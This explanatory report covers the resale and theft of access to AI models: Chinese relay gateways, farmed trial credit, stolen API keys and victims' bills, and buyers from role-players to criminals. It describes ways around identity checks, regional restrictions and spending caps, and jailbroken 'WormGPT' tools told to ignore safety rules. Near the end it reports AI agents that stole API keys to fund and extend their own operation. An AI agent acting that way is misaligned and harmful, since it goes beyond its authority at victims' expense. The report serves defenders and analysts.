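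Okta got its customer count from a status page that a configuration mistake had left open to anyone. The page listed 881 total users and 872 active ones. Kirk, summarising the research for Okta, describes this as nearly 900 active users "taking advantage of the service", which may overstate how many were using it. Hardly any subscription service has 99% of its registered users active, and "active" in this kind of software often just means that the operator hasn't suspended the account. The 872 could include people who signed up once and never paid. On the other hand, a single user could be another reseller with hundreds of customers.

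If the number is right, the business was probably modest. If each of the 872 customers used $200 worth of Claude a month at official prices, they would together pay Poison Claude between $9,000 and $26,000 a month. They would use about $174,000 of credit, equal to the $100 bonuses of more than 1,700 new accounts. The $200 is only an assumption, but the calculation gives an idea of how many accounts even a small gateway has to replace each month.

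Ecomagent, the other service, attributed its discounts to credit that cloud and AI companies give to startups. Google's grants go up to $350,000 and Anthropic's up to $100,000, so one successful application can supply as much credit as the bonuses on a thousand or more ordinary new accounts. Okta found an example in Ecomagent's instructions that pointed to Google's cloud platform as the source of its Claude access, but when the analysts tested the service, none of the responses carried the same marker. Ecomagent may have changed suppliers or been using several at once.

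Ecomagent had left a similar page open, and it too showed fewer than 1,000 users. The Hacker News put the number at nearly 970.

### Fake sign-ups

Gateways that rely on free credit need a constant supply of new accounts, and Okta's logs give some idea of how people create them. An AI video company that offered free trials received over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from only 251 network addresses. Okta's two descriptions of the logs give different periods. The technical post dates them from 1 June 2023 to 1 July 2026, while Kirk writes of a one-month period in 2026. The 2023 in the technical post is probably an error, because a start date of 1 June 2026 would fit both versions.

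If the attempts were spread over a month, they averaged 3,500 a day, or about 14 from each address. If they were spread over three years, they averaged only 93 a day, which a company might not notice. Okta does not say how many accounts resulted from the attempts.

The traffic came mainly through commercial proxies and VPNs (services that route a user's connection through another address) on networks in Lebanon, Indonesia and Thailand. But the most common email provider was qq.com, which is popular in China, and some of the VPNs are common among Chinese internet users. Okta concluded that people in China were very probably getting round regional restrictions. Other sign-ups used disposable email addresses, which suggests mass production of fake identities. So the 105,000 probably include both account farmers and people who wanted a single account for themselves. None of the evidence connects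 the video company's sign-ups with Poison Claude or Ecomagent.

AI companies have responded by asking for better proof of identity. In April 2026 Anthropic began requiring some users to show a government-issued document and take a live selfie. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that account suppliers already had ways around such checks. Some used AI to produce fake documents and faces, and others recruited people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. The article draws on informal conversations and desk research, so it is better evidence that these methods exist than of how common they are.

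Okta sells passkey support and recommends that AI companies require passkeys, which tie a login to a physical device. It says it has not yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but that may be partly because few services require them at sign-up, so fraudsters have little reason to use them.

### The relay market

These gateways are a large and fairly public industry in China, where users call them "transfer stations". Lenhard sorts the trade into four layers. Merchants sell virtual payment cards and accounts registered in bulk, pool operators combine hundreds of accounts, relays sell access to the pools under their own brands, and developers and companies buy that access. Many operators run both a pool and a relay.

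Besides farming free trials, operators pay with stolen cards, or pay normally and then have the bank reverse the charge after they have used the service. Some pass their customers' requests through the support chatbots of unrelated companies, and others use accounts for consumer coding tools that have an AI model built in. Qian also describes operators splitting one $200 monthly subscription among several customers, which works because a subscription allows far more use than $200 would buy at the API price. Qian says the share of the supply that comes from stolen cards is difficult to verify.

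Lenhard tracks 49 relays and has ranked them by discount. The cheapest had a median discount of 97.8% from official prices, and the tenth cheapest 94.1%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60 at around seven yuan to the dollar, a discount of some 98%. Lenhard describes this as $0.13 of official usage per dollar spent, but 0.13 is the price in yuan of one dollar of credit. Qian gives a more typical price of one yuan per dollar of credit, nearly eight times as much.

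These discounts overstate what customers save. AI providers charge much less for text they have recently processed for the same account, which matters in long coding sessions where the software repeatedly sends the same files. When a relay moves a customer between accounts, the customer loses that reduction and pays the full rate for the repeated text. Qian suspects that some operators also inflate usage on purpose, although customers can't easily distinguish this from the side effects of switching accounts. Zhang and colleagues found that some relays deliver a weaker model than they advertise.

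Lenhard's article relies mainly on one Chinese-language forum thread, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). An anonymous participant in the thread claimed to have handled 20 terabytes of traffic on the first day of running a relay. That is hard to believe for a new operator, given measurements by Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic. Team Cymru studied a cluster of 304 relays on American servers and found that customers in China and Hong Kong exchanged about 21 terabytes with the whole cluster over eight days in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (2026).

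Team Cymru also found a different mix of software than Lenhard did. Over eight days of scanning, it confirmed 10,867 relays, of which 87% ran a program called sub2api and 12% ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. Lenhard had found one-api and new-api almost everywhere, with one-api about four times as common. The samples probably differ because the researchers collected them differently. A scan can find only programs it knows how to recognise, and Lenhard's 49 are established relays with public prices, so neither sample is a reliable guide to the whole market.

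The sub2api project shows how commercial this market has become. Its GitHub page lists 26 sponsors, including 15 relays, seven sellers of residential proxies (which make traffic appear to come from a home connection) and two sellers of AI accounts. Developers have copied the code more than 8,000 times.

There is a related trade in credit that startups have received and don't need. For *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, Lenhard (2026) wrote to brokers as a prospective customer. One claimed to have an account that could spend $100,000 a day, and offered access through a gateway instead of handing over keys. Marketplaces for such credit list discounts of 30% to 80%. Other sites attribute their discounts to bulk buying, but Lenhard thinks even a 40% bulk discount would be very unlikely for anyone except an AI provider's biggest customers.

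Lenhard guesses that sellers are offering tens of millions of these credits, presumably in dollars. Brokers can exaggerate what they have to offer. The broker who promised $100,000 a day would supply $36 million in a year, enough to account for the whole estimate. The startups in this trade usually own the credit they sell, so most of it belongs to the grey market.

### What the operator can read

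A gateway decrypts the traffic it forwards, so its operator can read and store all of it. With a chatbot, this traffic is the user's questions and the answers. A coding assistant sends much more, including source code, error messages and the results of the commands it has run.

Okta warns that operators could leak or sell this material. Some may already do so. Qian writes that people in the trade use a Chinese saying, "one fish, three meals", for the three ways a relay earns money: marking up access, cheating on the model or the token count, and selling the logs. Several Chinese developers have said publicly that the logs are the real source of profit and that cheap access just attracts customers. Records of a strong model solving real programming problems would be valuable to anyone training a weaker one.

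Qian says nobody has verified whether operators systematically collect and sell logs, or who buys them. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear source circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They could have come from relays or from a paying customer. Qian also argues that prices as low as 5% or 10% of the official rate only make sense if operators profit from the logs. Poison Claude's prices weaken that argument, because free credit can explain a 90% discount without any sale of data. Stolen cards, which cost the operator almost nothing, can also explain it.

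The latest version of sub2api has a prompt-auditing feature that makes it easy for operators to review what customers send. Operators may simply want to protect their accounts, since a customer's dangerous request can get the underlying account banned. But customers have only the operators' word for how their data is used. One discount site in Lenhard's study publishes a data-processing agreement that promises compliance with European privacy law and names OpenAI and Anthropic as its subcontractors.

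### From one customer count to a market

Team Cymru's count of relays later passed 80,000. Multiplying that by the number of users on Poison Claude would give about 70 million customers. In the American cluster, however, only about 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to the 304 relays, or 13 for each relay, which would give about one million for 80,000 relays. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 70 because the first is based on users of one service and the second on addresses connecting to each relay.

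| Observation | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Claude's status page | 881 | Registered users of one service |
| Ecomagent's exposed page | Nearly 970 | Registered users of one service |
| Team Cymru's scans | Over 80,000 | Servers running relay software |
| American cluster of 304 relays | Over 4,000 | Addresses in China and Hong Kong that connected in eight days |
| Ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks | 3.6 million a month | Visits to their websites |

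Server counts can overstate the number of businesses, because one operator can run dozens of servers and a group of friends can use the same software to share a subscription without selling anything. Address counts can understate or overstate the number of people, since an office can share one address and a phone can use several in a day. The figure for website visits, which the link-sharing site skybrian-links quotes from Lenhard's article, counts a customer who checks their balance every morning about 30 times a month and misses one whose software connects to the gateway without loading the website.

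Relays also buy from each other. Only 17 relays in Team Cymru's study sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. Many of the others may have reached it through another relay or a proxy, or used a different provider. If one relay supplies ten smaller ones, its user list contains ten businesses whose customers appear on ten other lists, so adding up the lists would count some trade twice.

Poison Claude and Ecomagent are not a random sample. Okta could count their users only because the operators had made a basic mistake, which larger and more professional services may be less likely to make. Lenhard's traffic figures suggest that a few relays are far bigger than the rest. If so, the average number of customers depends mostly on large services whose customer numbers have never leaked.

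Even a correct total would not give the size of the trade in stolen access. Poison Claude and Ecomagent both attributed their low prices to free credit, and no researcher has measured what share of the 80,000 relays uses stolen keys or logins. A small share could still involve many victims, since 1% would be 800 servers, each with a pool of accounts to keep filled.

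## Victims' incident reports

A company whose key ends up in one of these pools usually doesn't know about the gateway. It sees a larger bill, or an AI service that none of its staff remember turning on. Some victims have called in investigators, who published part of what they found. Others have posted their bills online and asked for help.

### From estimates to real bills

In the first documented case, which Sysdig published in May 2024, the attack began with a flaw in an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. The flaw was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, according to Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024). Its catalogue number dates from 2021, so the owner had probably had years to install a fix. Brucato reports that some of the attackers' requests to AI models carried the signature of a program for sharing many AI accounts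 through one address. The attackers may therefore already have planned to resell the access.

Sysdig's figure of $46,000 a day for that case was a worst-case calculation. Its *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) put the worst-case cost above $100,000 a day. It also reported that attackers were now trying to enable models themselves, whereas in the first case they had used models already available to the account.

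Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026, describes break-ins that cost victims more than $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the intruders.

### The Mandiant cases

The material comes from several incidents in 2026 investigated by Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies hire to investigate break-ins. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, and in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, notes that the incidents involved several cloud and AI providers, not just Google's own cloud. According to Infor.pl, none of the victims was in Europe, but that may reflect who hired Mandiant more than where thieves look. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Google describing the criminals as "a diverse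 set" of groups that are after money.

One of these groups is UNC6993. (Mandiant uses "UNC", for "uncategorised", to label groups it has not yet matched to a known one.) UNC6993 broke into a victim's cloud system with a badly configured service account key (a credential meant for a program). It then gained the victim's AI access, tried to create more API keys and enabled AI services in the victim's projects. The charges quickly passed $100,000, according to TechRadar.

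The same group also targeted individual users with a web page that looked like an application form for joining a group of AI users. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that the page sent visitors to the real AI service and had them paste back data containing their session token.

A company that doesn't use AI can still get a large AI bill if it has a cloud account, because intruders can turn on AI services the victim had left off. Such a company is also less likely to have anyone watching AI spending. One intruder signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements and chose premium models. The intruder then repeatedly created and deleted temporary accounts to get around usage limits, and checked the billing page to see how much the victim was being charged.

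Google traced Jet Night, a gateway with a $60 monthly plan, to a victim's stolen keys. An intruder who supplied it with keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs, according to Help Net Security.

The calls averaged at least 17 a second over the eight hours. About a thousand people chatting with an AI model without a break would produce that much traffic if each sent one message a minute. Far fewer customers could produce it with coding agents, which make many calls for each instruction.

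The cost averages about $2 a call, which is expensive. If a model cost $10 per million tokens, $2 would buy 200,000 tokens, or roughly the text of two novels. A coding agent that sends a lot of code with every step could use that much in one call, but few people chatting would.

The cost per call may be lower, because the accounts differ on whether the whole bill came from those eight hours. Sugue reports the 500,000 calls and the nearly $1 million bill as separate findings. If it had all come from those eight hours, Google's one-day charge would have been close to $1 million, and "exceeding $100,000" would be an odd way to describe it. At $100,000 a day, eight hours would cost about $33,000, or just under 7 cents a call.

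Even at the lower figure, Jet Night could not have sold unlimited use for $60 a month and paid for the calls itself. The $60 would cover 30 calls at $2 each or about 900 at 7 cents, and a programmer with a coding agent could make 900 calls in a few days. Paying a $1 million bill would take the monthly fees of nearly 17,000 subscribers. Farmed credit could not easily have covered it either, since that would take the $100 bonuses of 10,000 new accounts. This volume of use therefore supports Google's argument that the service depended on stolen keys more strongly than the price alone does.

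TechRadar warns that costs can reach "six digits in six minutes", which is faster than in any of these cases. If the whole $1 million had built up evenly over eight hours, six minutes would have cost about $12,500.

In another case, an attacker registered an internet address that looked like one of the victim company's internal machines. The attacker used it to channel the company's AI access to a resale operation called newapi.pro, whose paying customers used up the company's quotas. Anyone reading the logs could easily have mistaken the traffic for the company's own. The name newapi.pro may not identify a particular business, because it is almost the same as new-api, the free program that many gateways run on.

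### Small firms

The best-documented small victim is a Mexican software firm with three developers that normally spent $180 a month on Google's AI services. In February 2026, somebody used its API key to run up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours, mostly on Gemini 3 Pro's text and image models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The firm's average daily spending rose from about $6 to about $41,000, nearly 7,000-fold. One of the developers described the spike on Reddit as 455-fold, which compares two days' spending with a normal month's.

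The developer reported the theft to the FBI and wrote that the charge would bankrupt the firm. In its first reply, Google cited its "shared responsibility" policy, under which it protects the data centres and customers protect their keys.

Some Reddit users thought Google was partly to blame, and Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* explains why. Google's customers use the same type of key for services such as Maps, where the key only identifies the customer and often appears in the code of a public website. If the owner later adds Gemini to the same project, that key can also run AI models at the owner's expense. The security company Truffle Security found 2,863 working keys of this kind on the public internet. Google says it now detects leaked keys and blocks them from accessing Gemini. The developer's account does not establish that the Mexican firm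 lost its key this way.

In May 2026, several Google Cloud customers made similar complaints. They had paid small monthly bills for months or years, often for Maps, before charges of thousands of dollars built up in minutes. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes weeks of argument over who was responsible. Google told The Register that the problem was industry-wide and not a security issue specific to its own services. Other providers also have problems with stolen keys, but a Maps key can also run Gemini because of how Google designed its keys.

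Amazon's customers have had comparable losses. Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes how attackers stole a three-person agency's access keys and ran Claude models through Amazon's cloud, leaving the agency with a $14,000 bill for one day.

| Victim | Use or charge | Time | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company whose keys fed Jet Night | Over 500,000 calls | Under 8 hours | At least 17 calls a second |
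| Organisation whose leaked credentials a botnet used | "Millions" of calls | About 24 hours | At least 23 calls a second |
| Company in a CrowdStrike case | Nearly 200,000 requests | 2 minutes | About 1,700 requests a second |
| Three-developer firm in Mexico | $82,314 | 48 hours | About $1,700 an hour |
| Three-person agency | $14,000 | One day | About $580 an hour |

The botnet (a network of hijacked computers) appears in a later Google report, summarised in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes the fastest case, which was reported by the security company CrowdStrike. The intruder found that access to the models was blocked, enabled it and sent requests until the provider's rate limit took effect. Some of those requests may have produced no answer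 and no charge.

### What gave the thefts away

For many victims the first sign of theft is the bill, which may not arrive until the end of the month. Online billing pages show charges sooner, but a former Amazon employee quoted by InfoQ (2026) complained that Amazon's billing data run 24 hours late, which makes its budget controls inefficient. At the rate of the Mexican theft, a 24-hour delay costs about $41,000.

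Automatic cost alarms also have gaps. The Register's *Bedrock and a hard place* describes an Amazon customer who ran up a $30,000 bill for Claude through their own use. Amazon's tool for detecting unusual costs missed it because the tool did not cover charges billed through Amazon's marketplace, as Claude's were. It would have missed a thief's use of Claude for the same reason.

A newly enabled AI service is a better signal, because it can appear before the spending starts. Companies rarely enable such services, and an administrator can quickly find out whether a colleague did it. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. An alert is useful only if somebody reads it promptly, since charges can start to build up within minutes.

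Requests for a larger quota are another early sign. Google described a case in September 2026 in which an intruder used a leaked GitHub token to enter a company's Google Cloud account. According to @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, the intruder enabled Google's Gemini Enterprise service, started large machines and set up AI software that anyone on the internet could reach. The intruder then asked Google for more of the graphics chips that run AI models, at the victim's expense. Creating a powerful new service account, changing the firewall and asking for more chips all leave records that the company could have checked against its plans.

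New accounts and requests from unfamiliar internet addresses can also reveal a theft. Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims*, an automated summary of research by the security firm FortiGuard Labs, lists both among the things to monitor. An unfamiliar address is a weaker signal than a newly enabled service because employees travel and companies often move their programs between data centres, which can cause many false alarms.

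### Why some misuse goes unnoticed

The thieves in these reports used the stolen access heavily over a short time. Crystal Morin of Sysdig said in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that attackers who keep their use moderate "might fly under the radar", while someone using two billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike.

Gateways pool accounts to keep the use of each one moderate. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* reports that one pool held 55 keys for the Chinese company DeepSeek alone, and that other pools draw on hundreds of accounts. If a gateway spread $1 million of use evenly over 500 accounts, each owner would pay $2,000. A company that spends $50,000 a month on AI would see a 4% rise and could easily mistake it for growth, while the Mexican firm's bill would be twelve times its usual size.

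Large companies may therefore be worse than small ones at spotting modest theft, even though they have more security staff. Their legitimate use also varies more. A team that starts using coding agents can double a department's bill in a week, so a finance office that expects AI costs to rise has little reason to question another increase. Giving each program its own key would help, because the company could see which program's use had changed, whereas a shared key shows only the total.

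If a company doesn't use AI, a single AI request in its account is suspicious, but the company may not have set up an alert for a service it never bought.

### Spending caps and address restrictions

A budget alert sends a message when spending passes a set amount, but the service keeps running. A quota limits the number of requests or tokens an account may use per minute or per day, and the provider can apply it to each request as it arrives. A spending cap is supposed to stop the service at a fixed sum, but it stops the service late if it relies on late billing data.

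A quota worth $50 a day would have allowed the Mexican firm about eight times its normal daily use and cut its loss from $82,314 to about $100. An alert based on day-old data would have reached the firm after it had lost half the money.

Larger companies find limits harder to set because a tight one interrupts their own work. In the Jet Night case, a limit of one call a second would have let through 28,800 calls in eight hours, about 6% of the actual number. At $2 each, those calls would still have cost nearly $58,000, so a limit has to count tokens or money as well as calls. Google also recommends separate quotas for each model, which let a company that mostly uses cheap models set a low limit on the most expensive ones, the ones gateway customers pay for.

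Caps protect an account only if the thief can't change them. An intruder with administrator powers can raise a limit or ask the provider to raise it, as the intruder in Google's September case did with the chips. Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (2026) describes claims by some customers who complained in May 2026 that automated systems had raised their spending limits to as much as $100,000, despite caps they had set. These customers were disputing their bills, so they had a reason to blame Google, but several gave the same account.

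When a thief reaches the spending cap, the owner's programs stop too. For most companies a day without AI is better than a $1 million bill, but a hospital or bank that relies on a model for urgent work might choose differently.

An address restriction makes a key work only from internet addresses that its owner has listed, such as those of the company's servers. It would stop the simplest kind of theft, in which somebody copies a key and uses it from a gateway's server. A restriction would probably have made the keys that fed Jet Night useless to the gateway, unless the intruder could also edit the list or create new keys. UNC6993 tried to create new keys, so restricting the old ones might not have stopped it for long.

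Restricting access to approved IP addresses does little against an intruder inside the victim's cloud. TechRadar describes one who set up publicly reachable relays in a victim's account and used them to offer models from several companies under the name D1337-KAIROS. Requests sent through such a relay reach the AI provider from the victim's own machines, whose addresses would be on any approved list.

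They also don't suit keys that appear in public web pages, because such a key has to work from every visitor's computer. The owner can instead restrict the key to one service. A key restricted to Maps can't be used to run Gemini. Infor.pl lists a similar measure among Google's recommendations, which is to use separate keys for different models so that the key for a simple tool doesn't give access to the most expensive ones.

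### Which victims become known

A theft enters Mandiant's records only if the victim notices it and then pays for an investigation. Small firms rarely do, and large companies may settle a modest loss with their provider. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, told journalists in Warsaw that Google had seen only a few such incidents at the start of 2026 and that a whole criminal ecosystem was now emerging. His account is good evidence that more cases are reaching Google, though some of the increase may come from companies that have learned to look for this kind of theft. Google has not said how many cases it handled.

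Incident reports exclude thefts that nobody noticed. AI providers can best estimate these because they can compare use across all their customers and recognise when one gateway sends traffic through many accounts. But they would still miss some, since a thief's requests can look much like the owner's.

The largest losses don't show what a typical victim loses. Google's $1 million figure is the top of a range, and Google has given no average or median. Reddit posts have a similar bias, because someone who loses $82,000 will probably post about it, while someone who loses $40 will probably just delete the key. Suppose that out of 100 thefts, one cost $1 million, nine cost $10,000 each and ninety cost $50 each. The total would be about $1.1 million, nearly all of it from one victim, and the typical victim would have lost $50. Multiplying the number of victims by the best-known loss would give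 $100 million.

Victims may also not have paid the full charges in these reports. A provider may cancel all or part of a disputed bill and bear the cost of running the models itself. That cost may be well below the price it charges. The Mexican developer was still hoping for a refund when the case became public.

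## Who buys

A victim's records rarely show who used the stolen access or why. By default, Amazon's cloud records each request to an AI model but not the prompt or the response. Researchers have instead captured what people typed when using a stolen key, read leaked customer lists and collected the reasons people give on forums. Without these, they inferred purposes from languages, prices and internet addresses. The captured prompts are the best evidence because the users didn't know they were being watched, but they come from a few accounts and many date from 2024.

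### Role-play and cheap chat

In 2024, thieves stole Amazon cloud keys from several clients of the security company Permiso and used them to target AI models. None of the clients had been recording prompts, so Permiso set up a honeypot that logged them. According to Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked*, staff put a working key in a file on GitHub on 25 June 2024, because nearly all the clients had lost theirs that way.

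Strangers began trying the key within minutes. Visitors from 12 networks repeatedly tested the account for six weeks, and on 5 August one of them began sending thousands of requests. The account answered more than 75,000 in two days, almost all of them sexual role-play, in which a user chats with an invented character. A small percentage involved the sexual abuse of children. Nearly all the requests came from one address in Moldova, which is consistent with a service forwarding its customers' messages.

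Amazon blocked the use about 35 hours after the surge began. The bill was $3,500, or just under 5 cents a request, according to journalist Brian Krebs's news site, Krebs on Security (2024). Amazon had warned Permiso about the exposed key on the first day, and an owner who acted on the warning would have lost very little, but Permiso left the key active to continue the experiment.

The traffic suggests a fairly small service, or a small part of a larger one whose other customers used different keys. The 75,000 requests over 35 hours average about 36 a minute, enough for 36 people chatting at once if each sent one message a minute.

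Ian Ahl of Permiso told Krebs that subscribers pay the operator of such a service, who runs their chats on a hijacked account to avoid paying for them. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because the honeypot recorded messages and no payments. Permiso could not identify the service. It found almost every character name it looked up on Chub, a site where people create and share chatbot characters, but called this evidence circumstantial. Chub denied any involvement and said it ran its own models on its own machines. Since Chub's users share their characters, people using other role-play software could easily have picked the same ones.

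Sysdig saw similar use of stolen Amazon credentials in 2024. About 95% of the prompts it captured were role-play, most of it adult. But 61,000 of the more than 85,000 requests arrived within three hours on 11 July, and another 15,000 arrived on 24 July. These two bursts made up 89% of the traffic, so the 95% figure may reflect the customers of only one or two services.

Sysdig explains that role-players need to buy access because programs such as SillyTavern provide the characters and the chat window, but users must connect a model themselves. Long conversations on a commercial model are expensive, and a market has grown up to sell cheaper access from paid accounts, free trials and stolen keys. Buyers may not know which of these they are using.

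Both samples miss the more careful users. The program that Permiso found most often in earlier thefts, oai-reverse-proxy, checks whether an account records prompts and by default skips any that does. Sysdig saw other intruders turn off recording. Hackers have more reason than role-players to avoid accounts that record prompts, so neither study can rule out that criminal use makes up a sizeable share of the total.

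The mix of buyers has probably changed since then, too. Coding assistants have become much more capable, and the gateways Okta studied in 2026 sold to people who wanted to use these assistants. Okta counted the customers but did not see their prompts. The high cost per call in the Jet Night case also fits coding agents better than chat.

Businesses use intermediaries as well. In 2026 researchers at the news site Cybernews found an unprotected store of files belonging to 302.ai, a Hong Kong service that offers many companies' models through one subscription. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, according to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. Some logs came from companies that used the service for everyday work, including a sex-doll manufacturer's customer-support chats. The leak does not show that 302.ai used stolen accounts, but a company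 that sends its customers' messages through one little-known intermediary might also use a cheaper one that relies on stolen accounts.

### People whom providers shut out

Some buyers can't get the models they want from the provider, perhaps because they lost an account for breaking the rules or live in a country where the provider doesn't sell. Chub's home page asked visitors, "Banned from OpenAI?" and offered uncensored alternatives from $5 a month. This advertisement suggests that sellers see a market in banned users, but it doesn't show how many such users there are.

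The strongest evidence that sanctions lead people to buy stolen access concerns one student. In 2024 Sysdig captured a Russian-language prompt about a degree project, a chatbot that would let students look up their timetables and marks. Names in the prompt showed that the writer was at a university in Russia, where Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services after the invasion of Ukraine. Sysdig calls this person an attacker, but believes that the prompts passed through a bot hosted outside Russia. If so, the student may have used the bot without knowing that the account behind it was stolen.

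Sysdig saw many other Russian prompts, but language is a poor guide to who can't buy these models legally. Many Russian speakers live outside Russia. English made up 80% of the prompts and Korean 10%, and South Koreans can buy the models legally. It is also unclear which prompts these percentages cover. Sysdig narrowed its results to about 4,800 prompts, close to 5% of the total, possibly by removing role-play, and the percentages may cover only those.

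The Chinese authorities ban or block the leading American models, and American companies don't sell them in China, partly because they fear that rivals will copy them. Okta concluded from sign-ups to an AI video company that people in China get round these restrictions. People who register directly with a company aren't customers of the resale trade, though some of their accounts may have ended up in it.

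Team Cymru's measurements of traffic from China and Hong Kong to relays are more direct. They record actual use only in a limited way, since they show where the customers were but not what they asked, and they don't show whether any of the relays ran on stolen accounts.

Anthropic has treated this demand as a serious problem. In September 2025 it restricted subsidiaries that offered its services in unsupported regions such as China. According to Okta, Anthropic also built a system that looked for signs of account abuse in Asian time zones, but plans to remove it because it has developed other methods. A time zone is weak evidence by itself, because China shares one with Singapore and Taiwan, where many people have ordinary accounts.

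Okta also lists privacy as an attraction of these services, since many don't ask customers for personal details. A person in a blocked country may need that to get access, and a criminal may want it as cover. Okta inferred these motives from what the services offer and did not survey their customers.

### Fraud and intrusion

A stolen key lets criminals use AI at someone else's expense and under someone else's name. Kirk points out that using someone else's account makes it much harder for investigators to trace an attack to its source.

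MONST3R-AI, which Bitsight's analysts found on a restricted criminal forum in 2026, is a hacking tool that looks for weaknesses in other people's computers with little human help. Help Net Security reports that the buyer pastes stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys into a control panel, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets. The seller doesn't host a model, so buyers of the tool would also need to get keys from the key trade. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling stolen keys purely to run such scanners.

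The seller claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines, or about five on each. Bitsight could not verify this, and a "finding" can be anything from a way into the machine to an out-of-date program. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were real. That may be true, but the advertisement is evidence only that the tool was offered, not that anyone bought it or used it with stolen keys.

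Amazon has recorded AI agents using stolen API keys to keep themselves running. Its decoy servers, which imitate popular software for accessing AI models, received requests that contained the agents' working notes. The notes, described in Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, show that the agents ran on Artex, an open-source security testing tool. They searched for exposed AI applications, copied the API keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the pool to access the AI they needed to find more keys. The operation started on 3 October 2026, and Amazon says it disrupted the operation on 5 November. The notes named hundreds of targets, but the agents may not have broken into all of them.

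*An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports another campaign in December, which lasted ten days and ran largely at the victims' expense. In Amazon's case, the people running the agents stole their own supply, so they would not appear in any count of buyers, although their victims lost keys in the same way as other victims did.

Other evidence of criminals using AI gives little indication of where they got it. In October 2026 SOCRadar, another security company, found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates (the partners who carry out attacks) of the ransomware groups INC and The Gentlemen. The servers held AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 versions of file-locking software (Ahmed, 2026, *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*). These are records of real criminals at work, but an affiliate can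 use AI through an ordinary paid account, a free one or a model on a private server.

#### The WormGPT customer list

The largest customer list attributed to a criminal AI service, WormGPT, covers about 19,000 people. The original WormGPT, a chatbot without safety rules, appeared on a hacking forum in June 2023 and cost roughly €60 to €100 a month. Its developer built it on GPT-J, a free model from 2021, and closed it in August 2023 after heavy press coverage. Other people then used the name. According to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), the leaked customer records reportedly come from wormgpt.ai, a public website with no verifiable connection to the original developer.

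A BreachForums member posted data allegedly taken from WormGPT in February 2026. WormGPT's operators have not confirmed the breach. Zimmermann's *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* reports that Cybernews journalists examined a sample and found it consistent with real user records. The sample included each user's plan, the currency and the amount paid. If the records are real, they are better evidence than forum posts, because they show people who signed up and, in some cases, spent money.

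They are still poor evidence about stolen access. Two tools that criminals sold as WormGPT in 2024 and 2025 ran on existing models, Mixtral and Grok, with instructions to ignore the safety rules. Mixtral is an open-weight model, so the seller needed no account to run it. The Grok version needed an account with Grok's developer, which could have been stolen or one that the seller paid for. No one has published the source of wormgpt.ai's models.

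Some of the customers were not criminals. SOCRadar's analysts bought access from a site using the name, and journalists and curious teenagers could have done the same. The analysts received a Telegram bot that wrote a simple program for recording keystrokes, a fake Google login page and some weak ransomware. A skilled hacker would gain little from it, so the 19,000 are probably mostly beginners and people who wanted to see what a "criminal AI" could do.

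#### What criminals say they want

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied motives more systematically in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*. Dupont and Whelan are university criminologists, and Paquette works for Flare, which supplied the data. The three selected 163 of 12,707 discussions from the first seven months of 2025 and coded the messages by hand. The 163 discussions had 1,661 contributors on 21 forums.

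Misuse of ordinary commercial models was the most common theme, with 24.4% of the coded passages, and more than half of these were about jailbreaking. Getting free access by hacking or faking subscriptions made up only 2.8% of all passages. One example was an advertisement for Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription, at $80 each. People who write about AI crime therefore seem to worry more about a model's refusals than its price. A cheap stolen account doesn't prevent refusals, because the provider's safety rules still apply.

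Dupont and colleagues found that some contributors preferred open-weight models, mainly because they had fewer restrictions and offered more privacy. Cost mattered less. Others replied that a model on a home computer could not compete with the commercial ones. Experienced members also warned that OpenAI and Anthropic monitor conversations and cooperate with the police. Such fears might lead a careful criminal to use a stolen account or to avoid commercial models altogether.

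About 18% of the passages expressed doubts about AI, and the study concluded that criminals were still experimenting. That was a fair description of early 2025, but the autonomous campaigns of late 2026 suggest that at least some criminals have since moved well beyond experimenting. Rapid7 now counts stolen accounts and hijacked keys as part of criminals' regular supply of AI.

### Companies that copy a model

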